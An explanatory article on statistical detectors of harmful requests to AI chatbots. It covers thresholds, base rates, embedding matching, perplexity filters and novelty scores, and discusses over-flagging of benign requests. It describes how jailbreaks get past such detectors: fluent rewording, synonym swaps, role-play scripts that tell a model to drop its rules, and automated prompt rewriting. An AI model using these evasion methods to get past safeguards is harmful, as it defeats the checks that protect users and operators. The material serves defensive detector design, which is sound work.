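# Detecting harmful requests by novelty and by prediction sets

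## What is a harmful-request detector, and what does it have to decide?

A harmful-request detector is a program that flags messages to an AI system that ask for something dangerous, such as working malware or help with a fraud. Companies that offer chatbots and coding assistants run detectors alongside the model that writes the answers, because training the model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get the model to give a harmful answer anyway.

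Many detectors depend on examples of harm. Some compare each new request with a store of known harmful ones, and others are classifiers trained on requests that people have labelled safe or harmful. But people who want to misuse a model can invent harmful requests that nobody has collected. Two other designs come from statistics. One models ordinary requests and flags unusual ones. The other, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels with a stated error rate instead of a single label. Judging either design requires understanding the decision a detector makes, and most of that understanding comes from elementary probability.

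### Position, score and threshold

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, sorts detectors by whether they act before the request reaches the model, while the model computes, or after it has replied. A request detector acts before the request reaches the model. Stopping a request there saves the cost of running the main model (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*). But the detector has to work without seeing the reply, and an innocent-looking request can still lead to a harmful reply, so some services check the output as well.

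A harmful-request detector takes in a text and returns "allow" or "block". It usually computes a score for the request and flags the request if the score is above a threshold. What to do with a flagged request is a separate choice. Many services refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company runs classifiers on every user request to Fable 5 and by default passes flagged requests to a less capable model, which answers instead. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can cause a request to be flagged.

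A detector needs the text in numerical form to compute a score. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small safety classifier for Polish that turns each text into 768 numbers and uses them to compute five scores, one for each category of harm (hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime, self-harm). The default threshold is 0.5, and whoever runs the classifier can change it.

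The table shows ten invented requests with invented scores.

| Request | True label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write a text message that tricks a pensioner into sending me his bank code | harmful | 0.94 |
| Write a program that locks a clinic's files until it pays | harmful | 0.91 |
| How do I kill a Python process that won't stop? | safe | 0.72 |
| Write posts to drive a classmate out of school | harmful | 0.66 |
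| What did mustard gas do to soldiers in 1917? | safe | 0.41 |
| Make a payslip from a firm I never worked for, for my loan application | harmful | 0.38 |
| Can I take ibuprofen with a cold remedy? | safe | 0.22 |
| Make this email sound less angry | safe | 0.09 |
| Give me a recipe for lentil soup | safe | 0.05 |
| Convert 40 miles to kilometres | safe | 0.02 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the top four requests. Recall is the share of harmful requests that it flags, which is three out of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of safe requests that it flags, which is one out of six, or 17%. The false alarm is the Python question, which uses a violent word but isn't about violence. (XSTest, one of the test sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 250 safe prompts of this sort.) Lowering the threshold to 0.3 means the detector also flags the payslip request, which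 raises recall to 100%, and the history question, which doubles the false positive rate to 33%. At 0.8, the detector flags no safe requests but misses half of the harmful ones.

AUROC and FPR@95 summarize the scores without fixing a threshold in advance. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random safe one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful requests. With only four harmful requests, the threshold has to catch all four, which also flags two of the six safe requests, so FPR@95 is 33%.

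Wróbel and colleagues made this kind of trade-off in a released product. The first version of their classifier flagged talk of crime too readily, and the second corrected the calibration. On 3,000 ordinary user prompts, the smaller model's false positive rate fell from 1.20% to 0.63%. On a set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, its recall fell from 70% to 56%. They accepted the lower recall, reasoning that false alarms erode trust and may lead people to turn off the safety feature.

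### The best possible score

Suppose we knew the distributions p_safe(x) and p_harm(x), which describe how often each possible request x occurs among safe requests and among harmful ones. In practice, x is the request's embedding, since long requests rarely recur word for word. The best score for a detector would then be the ratio p_harm(x)/p_safe(x). Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, at any given false positive rate, no detector has higher recall than one that flags every request whose ratio exceeds some threshold.

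Flagging a request x adds p_safe(x) to the false positive rate and p_harm(x) to recall. The ratio test achieves the highest recall because it flags the requests that add the most recall per unit of false positive rate, until it reaches the allowed rate. The short proof in *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) compares it with any other detector whose false positive rate is the same or lower, leaving out the requests that both flag. The requests that only the ratio test flags have ratios above the threshold, and those that only the other detector flags have ratios at or below it. The second group adds no more to the false positive rate than the first and adds less recall per unit, so the other detector cannot catch more harm.

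The ratio has the highest true positive rate at every false positive rate, so it also has the best AUROC and the best FPR@95. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) notes this for the parallel problem of telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

The ratio can distinguish requests that a plain measure of rarity can't. As an invented example, suppose a question in Faroese about boiling potatoes makes up one in 10 million safe requests and one in a billion harmful ones. Suppose also that a long role-play script telling the model to forget its rules makes up one in 10 million safe requests but one in 10,000 harmful ones. The two are equally rare in safe traffic, but their ratios of harmful to safe frequency are 0.01 and 1,000.

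The theorem assumes that both distributions are fully known, but a service knows neither. It has many samples of safe requests and past samples of harmful ones, but p_harm keeps changing as people think of new things to ask for. The designs differ in which part of the ratio they try to estimate.

A nearest-neighbour matcher flags a request that lies close to a stored harmful example. This closeness is a rough proxy for p_harm, and p_safe affects the matcher's decisions only through the choice of threshold.

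A novelty detector fits a density estimator, a model of how probable each kind of request is, to ordinary traffic and flags any request with a low p_safe. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to a ratio test in which the other distribution is a constant. For requests, this means assuming that harm is spread evenly over everything a person could type. This is a strong assumption, and much of the case for or against novelty detection depends on how wrong it is.

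A guard model is a classifier trained on both harmful and harmless requests. It learns the boundary between them without modelling either distribution separately. *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024) explains that, with the usual training objectives, such a classifier approximates a quantity that increases with the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. But that ratio is specific to the harm in the training data.

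Conformal prediction takes a score from any of these detectors and chooses thresholds that meet a stated error rate, without estimating either distribution. It chooses them using a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), for instance, works with four existing classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma.

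### When harm is rare

Recall and the false positive rate don't account for how common harmful requests are, which matters a great deal when a detector is in use. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 safe ones, which is 19,980. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is therefore 950 out of 20,930, or about 4.5%.

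Better recall alone would hardly help, since a detector that caught every harmful request would still have a precision of only 4.8%. For half the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the false positive rate has to fall below 0.1%. Zhang and Wischik's Bayesian version of the argument implies that the odds of harm after seeing a request are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of how typical the request is of harmful traffic to how typical it is of safe traffic. If the prior odds are 1 to 999, that ratio has to reach 999 before the request is as likely to be harmful as safe.

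Whether 1 in 1,000 is a realistic rate depends on the service and on what counts as harm. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, collected from a public chatbot demo, are toxic. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) puts mistreatment of the AI at no more than 4.96% of user turns in a large collection of English chatbot conversations, and at 0.90% after correcting for false alarms. Those figures include insults, so they don't measure the rate of harmful requests. Most flags can be wrong even when harmful requests are more common than 1 in 1,000. In an example from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), 8% of queries are malicious and the detector correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of benign ones, but only 44% of its flags are correct.

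Wróbel and colleagues found this in real traffic when they ran several guard models on 3,000 randomly chosen Polish prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a false positive rate of 9.3%, and 13.6% of its flags were correct. The smaller Bielik model had a false positive rate of 0.63%, and 78% of its flags were correct. The annotators judged each model by its own definition of harm, which is fair to the models but makes them harder to compare. They also read only the prompts that at least one model had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts each model missed.

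Test sets tend to hide the effect because their makers include many harmful examples. *Baszta* (2026), which presents another Polish classifier, uses one set that is 43.7% harmful. On such a set, the detector with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of 97%, against 4.5% on the traffic above. *Baszta* also warns that systems may rank differently on such a set than on live requests, since a detector that flags many requests can score well on the first and poorly on the second.

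Services deal with this in two ways. One is to make false alarms very rare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an Anthropic system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, counting both correct and mistaken refusals. The other is to check flagged requests again. In the same system, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If a second detector with the same error rates examined the 20,930 flagged requests, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would keep about 903 harmful requests and 400 safe ones, for a precision of 69%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because different classifiers often make mistakes on the same requests.

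### Harmful, unfamiliar, ambiguous

Harmfulness, unfamiliarity and ambiguity are different properties of a request, but it is easy to assume that a request is probably harmful because it is strange or because the classifier is unsure about it. A request is harmful if answering it would help someone do damage. It is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if the detector's reference data contain little like it. It is ambiguous if people who understand it still disagree about whether it is harmful, often because that depends on who is asking.

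The Faroese potato question is plainly harmless, but it is unfamiliar to a detector built on English traffic. Someone else might ask, in everyday English, how to move their grandmother's savings into their own account without her noticing. That request is plainly harmful, but its wording and topic resemble many ordinary banking questions, so a novelty detector may well let it through. Novelty detection has its best chance with requests that are both harmful and unfamiliar. For example, no store of past harmful requests contains a question about how a burglar could open a smart lock that went on sale last week.

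Both familiar and unfamiliar requests can be ambiguous. "How can I read the messages on my daughter's phone?" is a familiar question that both worried and controlling parents ask. A toxicology question in the shorthand of a small research field can be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives live vaccines as an example of dual-use research, since their makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The company blocks requests about such research along with clearly harmful ones, and it also blocks some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to narrow that margin, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

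Enough Faroese data would make the potato question familiar to the detector, but ten thousand more labels on the phone question would only measure the annotators' disagreement more precisely. Wróbel and colleagues treat disagreement in roughly this way, as something to measure. They train their classifier on the percentage of annotators who call a text harmful, so a text with 66% agreement differs from a unanimous one.

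Finding unfamiliar inputs and avoiding errors also need different scores. Paplhám and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which they knew every quantity exactly. The best score for finding unfamiliar inputs picked out the region with little training data, while the best score for avoiding errors overall picked out the region where the right answer was noisy. A guard model's output does not distinguish between these two cases. A score near 0.5 may come from a request that annotators disagreed about or from one unlike anything in the training data, and the model can just as easily be confident and wrong about the second kind.

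## How does matching against known harmful requests work, and when is it enough?

A nearest-neighbour matcher, which compares requests with stored harmful ones, is easy to build because it relies mostly on an off-the-shelf embedding model. Its operator can update it for a new attack by adding one example. It works very well on harmful requests that closely resemble stored ones but poorly on others.

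### The procedure

Matchers usually measure how close two embeddings are by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them when each is pictured as an arrow. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, it is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

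Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a very plain matcher. They started with 15,237 English prompts that a public dataset labels unsafe. They removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two guard models agreed that it was unsafe. That left 13,811 prompts, and an embedding model turned each one into 1,024 numbers. The detector embeds a new request x in the same way and computes

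s(x) = max f(x)·c, taken over all stored embeddings c,

where f(x) is the request's embedding. It blocks the request if s(x) is at least τ, the threshold. To choose τ, they took the value with the highest recall among those that kept the false positive rate on separate labelled examples to about 1%. For English prompts from the same dataset, τ came out at 0.79.

Suppose the store contains a request for a text message that tricks a pensioner out of his bank code, and someone now asks for a WhatsApp message that gets an old man to reveal his PIN. If the similarity between the two requests is 0.84, the matcher blocks the new one. A request for a fake payslip might have a similarity of only 0.55 to its nearest stored example, so the matcher would let it through.

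An operator has to choose a separate similarity threshold for each embedding model. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) shows why in its study of semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one and so involve the same matching problem. In one embedding model, random pairs of questions have an average similarity of about 0, and a threshold of 0.55 is reasonable. In another, random pairs average 0.69 to 0.76, so the same threshold would match almost everything.

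The last step is to add new examples as people find them. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. The system checks both the request and the reply, and when the first check misses an attack that the second catches, it adds the attack to the store. Its detection rate on requests rose from about 3% with an empty store to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. For attacks that reuse a fixed script, such as a role-play in which the chatbot has no rules, the rate came close to 100% after a few examples. It stayed much lower for PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. The system also can't add attacks that both checks miss.

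### Templates and varied harm

Alanova and colleagues found the same split with their fixed store. On a collection made up mostly of standard jailbreak templates, the matcher's AUROC was 0.993, and it caught 91.9% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. On Aegis 2.0, an Nvidia collection with many kinds of unsafe prompts, its AUROC was about 0.62, and it caught 3.3% at the same false positive rate. If 1,000 of a million requests were harmful, a matcher that performed as it did on Aegis 2.0 would catch 33 of them and flag about 10,000 safe requests.

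A larger store of examples doesn't necessarily help. The score is the largest similarity to any stored example, so adding an example can raise a request's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, recall and the false positive rate can therefore rise but not fall. Alanova and colleagues measured this on English prompts from the dataset that supplied their store. With a quarter of the examples, the matcher caught 94.8% of harmful prompts and flagged 63.2% of safe ones. Using all the examples raised recall to 98.1%, but the false positive rate rose much more, to 80.1%. An operator who adds examples every week therefore has to keep checking the threshold against ordinary traffic.

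### Matching the tactic instead of the text

One way to catch reworded attacks is to compare something more abstract than their text. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, match what they call the essence of an attack. A language model lists the tactics in each known jailbreak and combines them into a short description, for example that the prompt gives the chatbot an amoral persona and tells it to disregard ethical rules. The system stores embeddings of these descriptions.

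A new request goes through the same abstraction. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?", which was a false alarm in the earlier table of invented scores, becomes a neutral technical question about ending a process. If the description is close enough to a stored one, the system retrieves up to five of the nearest attacks, and a language model classifies the request using those attacks as context. If no stored description is close enough, the system classifies the request directly.

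With this defence, about 6% of attacks succeeded, both in their original wording and after eight methods of disguising them, and the false positive rate was 2.18%. A baseline called "Embedding" let through 36% of the original attacks and 45% of the disguised ones, with a false positive rate of 12%. This baseline, from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), is a logistic regression classifier trained on embeddings, so the comparison doesn't show that matching essences works better than matching texts. The original attacks are also the ones from which Xiang and colleagues extracted the stored essences, and the disguised ones are variants of them. A language model makes the final judgement, so the low error rates aren't due to the matching step alone.

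An essence describes how a request tries to get past the safeguards, but not what the request asks for. A plainly worded request for posts meant to drive a classmate out of school uses no such tactic, so it should resemble nothing in the store, and the direct classification has to catch it.

### Matching class averages

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) describes JDPI, a method that stores averages instead of individual examples and covers harmless texts as well as harmful ones. JDPI first retrains the embedding model to place texts of the same class close together and texts of different classes far apart. It then sorts each class into between 4 and 12 clusters and stores the average embedding of each cluster.

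For a new request, JDPI finds the distance d_h to the nearest harmful average and the distance d_b to the nearest harmless one, where distance means 1 minus cosine similarity. The harm score is

e^(−d_h/T) / (e^(−d_h/T) + e^(−d_b/T)),

where T controls how sharply the score reacts to a difference between the two distances. Take T = 0.1 and a request at distance 0.2 from the nearest harmful average. If the nearest harmless average is 0.5 away, the score is 0.95. If it is only 0.15 away, the score is 0.38, although the request is just as close to known harm as before.

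Retraining the embedding model raised JDPI's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four test collections. JDPI also beat the guard model Llama Guard 3 on all four. The gap was largest on WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look like attacks. JDPI's accuracy there was 95.2%, and Llama Guard's was 71.2%. However, Qiu and Li fitted JDPI to each collection before testing it and used Llama Guard as released.

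A fairer test is their comparison with a simple classifier trained on the same retrained embeddings. On complete prompts the classifier was more accurate on all four collections, by between 0.3 and 5.6 points, though it used about three to four times as many labelled examples. So most of JDPI's lead over Llama Guard probably comes from adapting the embeddings to the test data, and little of it from matching. When Qiu and Li fitted the detectors on one collection and tested them on another, average accuracy fell to about 72% for JDPI and 70% for the classifier. (A later section compares detectors on kinds of harm left out of their training.)

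### TikTok's retrieval system

The best evidence for matching comes from video moderation. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok uses against harmful trends, where many similar videos appear in a short time. Moderators or a clustering algorithm pick typical videos, called seeds. The system scores each new video by its highest cosine similarity to any seed. The action it takes, such as restricting the video or sending it to a moderator, depends on which thresholds the score passes.

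The offline test covered 25 emerging trends of 200 to 20,000 videos each, mixed with random other videos. The researchers used a random 5% of each trend as seeds. Retrieval had an AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.85 for a conventional classifier that had not seen these trends. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when harmful items are rare, was 0.96 for retrieval and 0.35 for the classifier.

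They then checked three live trends by hand. Retrieval found 96% to 100% of the videos in each, while the classifier found less than 3%. With retrieval, TikTok could respond to a new trend within a day, whereas updating the classifier took five days on average. The cost of handling trends also fell by more than 80%.

These are large differences, but they concern videos rather than requests to an AI system, and the seeds came from the same trends that the researchers tested. The experiment therefore measures only how well the system finds the rest of a trend that someone has already noticed. The three live trends contained only 486 videos. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they found all the videos in each trend, and the recall figures are too high if both systems and the reviewers missed some. The embedding model had also learned from 430 million videos, more than half of them with detailed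 labels, so a handful of seeds was enough only after extensive labelling.

The closest equivalent to a trend among requests is probably a jailbreak script that people copy from a forum and paste before their own questions. Matching should be enough to detect these requests if somebody reports the script early and ordinary users don't write anything like it.

Even then, fine-tuning a classifier can also be a quick response. Peng and colleagues took a single observed example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many imitations, and fine-tuned a guard model on them. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15 for altered versions of the strategies. The fine-tuned guard also performed better on the altered versions than the logistic regression on embeddings did. TikTok's five-day delay comes from its own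 process for updating a video classifier, and a service that screens text may be able to retrain faster.

### A matcher is already a density estimator

Matching and density estimation sound like opposites, since one looks things up and the other models a distribution. But the distance to a neighbour gives an estimate of density. If the k-th nearest of n stored examples is at distance r, the estimated density at the request is

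k / (n V_d r^d),

where d is the number of dimensions and V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in that many dimensions. *Nonparametric Divergence Estimation with Applications to Machine Learning on Distributions* (2012) credits this estimate to Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry, who published it in 1965.

The formula divides a share of the examples by the space they occupy. Suppose we have 100 examples in two dimensions, and the fifth nearest is 0.2 away. A circle of that radius has an area of π × 0.2² ≈ 0.126 and holds 5% of the examples, so the estimated density is 0.05/0.126, or about 0.40. If the fifth nearest were 0.4 away, the same 5% would be spread over four times the area, and the estimate would be about 0.10.

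With k, n and d fixed, a smaller distance always means a higher estimated density. So in the two-dimensional example, flagging requests whose fifth-nearest harmful example is within 0.2 is the same as flagging requests where the estimated density of harmful requests is at least 0.40. A cosine threshold works the same way, because r² = 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity) for embeddings of length 1. The matcher of Alanova and colleagues uses k = 1, so its score ranks requests by a crude estimate of p_harm.

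The estimate is good for ranking requests, but its value shouldn't be taken as the actual density. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, use k − 1 in place of k, which removes most of the bias and would turn 0.40 into 0.32. They also show that the estimate is unreliable where examples are sparse, because the ball must be so large that it averages over very different regions. High dimensions make the estimate even less reliable. With d = 1,024, increasing the distance by 10% divides the estimated density by more than 10^42.

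The same tool can also detect novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) stores embeddings of normal training images, measures the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest neighbour and flags the image if that distance is large. The same method can be applied to requests by storing embeddings of ordinary traffic and flagging any request that is far from them. This rule is based on p_safe. The formula also works with other distances, including the Mahalanobis distance, which the next section explains.

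The designs differ in whose examples the operator stores and how the operator sets the threshold. The table compares two invented requests with 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, using k = 5 and two dimensions.

| | Distance to fifth harmful example | Estimated p_harm | Distance to fifth safe example | Estimated p_safe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4 |
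| Request B | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.25 |

A matcher that stores only harmful examples gives requests A and B the same score. But the best possible score is the ratio of the two densities, which is 16 times higher for A than for B. A matcher that stores both kinds of example can estimate that ratio. JDPI does something close to this by comparing two distances. *Class-RAG* (2024) retrieves the nearest safe and unsafe examples and passes them to a language model trained as a classifier.

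Adjusting the threshold makes up for only part of what a one-sided store leaves out. An operator can run a matcher or a novelty detector on ordinary traffic and choose the threshold that flags 1% of requests. This sets the overall false positive rate, but the matcher still can't distinguish A from B. The novelty detector can, because A is farther from the safe examples, but it can't separate two requests that are equally rare in safe traffic, such as the Faroese potato question and the role-play script.

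### Where matching fails

A harmful request that is far from every stored example gets past the matcher. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested a matcher in front of several small open models, using 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts per model. About 25% to 30% of the attacks still succeeded against the larger models. The matcher must have missed at least that many, and perhaps more, since a model can refuse an attack that the matcher lets through.

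Attackers can also deliberately reword their requests to look less like the ones in the store. When Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words with synonyms, more attacks got past the store. Their overall detection rate didn't fall, because a second tool compares requests with written summaries of known attack strategies. A service with only the store would have detected fewer of the reworded attacks.

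Matching can also make the opposite error and flag a harmless request because it shares its subject with a harmful one. An embedding reflects topic and vocabulary as well as purpose, so a question about what mustard gas did to soldiers in 1917 may lie close to a stored request for instructions to make the gas. Qiu and Li measured a version of this problem using chats with harmful vocabulary but harmless aims. When JDPI was given the user's earlier messages, it flagged 45% of these chats, even though it stores harmless averages as well as harmful ones. It flagged none of the completely harmless chats.

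Using the same radius around every example also causes errors. Suppose a store of known harmful requests contains 300 nearly identical bank-scam requests and one about tampering with an insulin pump. The radius around the scams should be small, because many customers ask ordinary banking questions that resemble them. Hardly anyone asks about the inside of an insulin pump, and a reworded version of that request might lie fairly far from the only example, so it needs a large radius. A single radius will either flag too many ordinary banking questions or miss the reworded pump request.

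Using the k-th neighbour doesn't solve this by itself. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) contrasts estimates that count the points in a ball of fixed size with estimates that fix k and let the ball grow until it holds k points. A matcher with one distance threshold is effectively the first kind, even if it uses the k-th neighbour, because the fifth-nearest example is within 0.2 of a request exactly when a ball of radius 0.2 around the request holds at least five examples.

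Semantic caches have the same difficulty. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) reports an earlier finding that correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily in similarity, and that the best threshold varies widely from one embedding to another. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) also needed different thresholds for classifiers that score request embeddings. Their default of 0.25 caught every attack of two types, but they had to lower it to 0.03 for a third type, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template.

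*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) reports that recent work on caches gives each stored prompt its own threshold. TikTok's system similarly checks a seed's precision at different thresholds before relying on it. A request matcher could do the same, with a small radius around each bank scam example and a large one around the insulin pump example. But setting a radius well requires labelled requests near the example, and a newly added example has none.

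## How does a detector measure how unusual a request is?

A novelty detector needs only ordinary requests, which a service has in the millions. It gives each new request a novelty score, which is higher the less the request resembles ordinary traffic. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Christopher Bishop, 1994) described the approach as a way to notice when a neural network in industrial use receives inputs unlike its training data. Novelty scores differ in whether they use a request's words or its embedding, and in the shape they assume for ordinary traffic.

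### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the request one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a request of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token i | the tokens before it).

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short request probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

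Odd spelling and word order affect perplexity much more than meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three sentences under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" scores 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the score to 237, while mistyping "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

This made perplexity a natural defence against one early kind of jailbreak, in which a program searches for a string of tokens that stops the model from refusing. The strings usually look like gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter against such attacks on five models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so by design the filter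 let all of those through. It caught at least 99% of the attacks on every model, but it also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a detector with that false positive rate would have a precision below 2% even if it caught every harmful request.

The researchers also tried a filter that checks the request in windows of 10 tokens. Averaging over a whole request can hide a short burst of gibberish. If 80 tokens have an average surprise (the negative log of the probability) of 3 and the last 20 have an average of 9, the overall average is only 4.2, but a window within the last 20 averages about 9. When the researchers changed the attack search to favour strings with low perplexity, almost all the resulting attacks could pass the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions,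 more than the plain filter did.

An attacker can avoid both filters by writing in normal prose. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent attacks at five thresholds, and the filter flagged none of them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that perplexity worked extremely well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. Part of the problem is that the score compares a request with the language model's training text, which may be quite different from the requests sent to, say, a coding assistant.

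### Mahalanobis distance

Distances between embeddings can capture unusual topics as well as unusual wording. The simplest novelty score is the ordinary distance from the average embedding of safe requests. But safe requests vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a departure means more where there is little variation. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

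where x is the embedding, μ is the mean of the reference embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

If two dimensions have mean 0, variances 4 and 0.25, and no correlation, the Mahalanobis distance of a point from the centre is √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25). The point (3, 0) has a distance of √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) has a distance of √(2.25/0.25) = 3. The second point is more unusual because it lies three standard deviations from the centre and the first lies one and a half, even though the second is half as far away in ordinary distance.

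The distance also accounts for correlation. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of about 1.03 and (1, −1) a distance of about 4.5, even though each coordinate in both points is ordinary on its own.

If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the log of the density at a point is a constant minus d²/2, where d is the point's Mahalanobis distance. Ranking requests from smallest to largest distance therefore ranks them from most to least probable. In the first example, the density at (3, 0) is about 29 times the density at (0, 1.5).

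Correcting for variance can greatly improve detection in text. In one test in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), Mahalanobis distance separated toxic texts from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for ordinary distance. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that directions with little variance help detect anomalies in images, even though they may be useless for classifying them.

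The score depends on the Gaussian assumption, which real embeddings often violate. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that a major cause in image models is that embedding lengths vary more than the fitted Gaussian implies, and fixes this by scaling every embedding to length 1. Many text embedding models already output embeddings of length 1.

The score also depends on what the operator puts in the reference data. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance to detect jailbreaks, but its reference data contain both harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones. The detector is designed to detect signs of an attack, so it should let through a plain request for ransomware, which the model's training is left to handle.

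### Mixtures and boundaries

A Gaussian can misjudge how unusual a request is because it has only one centre, while ordinary traffic covers many topics. Suppose half of all requests are about coding and lie around −5 on some axis, and the other half are about cooking and lie around +5, each group with variance 1. A Gaussian fitted to all of them has mean 0 and variance 26. It gives a request at 0 a distance of zero, the lowest possible score, although hardly any requests are there.

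A Gaussian mixture adds several Gaussians together:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K),

where the weights w add up to 1 and the novelty score is −log p(x). With one component for coding and one for cooking, the density at 5 is about 134,000 times the density at 0. The operator has to choose the number of components K. Too few will merge separate topics, and too many will fit accidents of the sample.

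If the reference data already have topic labels, a simpler version uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest topic's mean. *MahaVar* (2026) describes the standard form of this score, in which each class has its own mean but all classes share one covariance matrix. The labels may not matter much for detecting novelty, because in the 2020 study of images, a single Gaussian that ignored the classes did almost as well as one per class.

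A one-class support vector machine skips the density and looks for a boundary around most of the reference data. Its score is

s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x),

and it flags x when s(x) is above 0. Here k(xᵢ, x) = e^(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) is close to 1 when x is near the reference example xᵢ and close to 0 when it is far away. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ. Most weights come out as zero, so the score depends on a limited number of examples near or outside the boundary, known as support vectors. A setting called ν limits the share of reference examples outside the boundary. With 10,000 safe requests and ν = 0.05, at most 500 lie outside, and at least 500 are support vectors.

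The boundary can follow an irregular shape that would take many Gaussians to describe, but it depends heavily on γ. If γ is very large, only near-copies of reference requests count as normal. If γ is very small, the boundary becomes smooth and rounded, and includes the gaps between topics.

### The most probable point is not typical

All these scores rate the most probable point as the most normal, even though in many dimensions that point is not typical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but that sequence almost never occurs. Real sequences usually have about 600 heads, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads than have 1,000.

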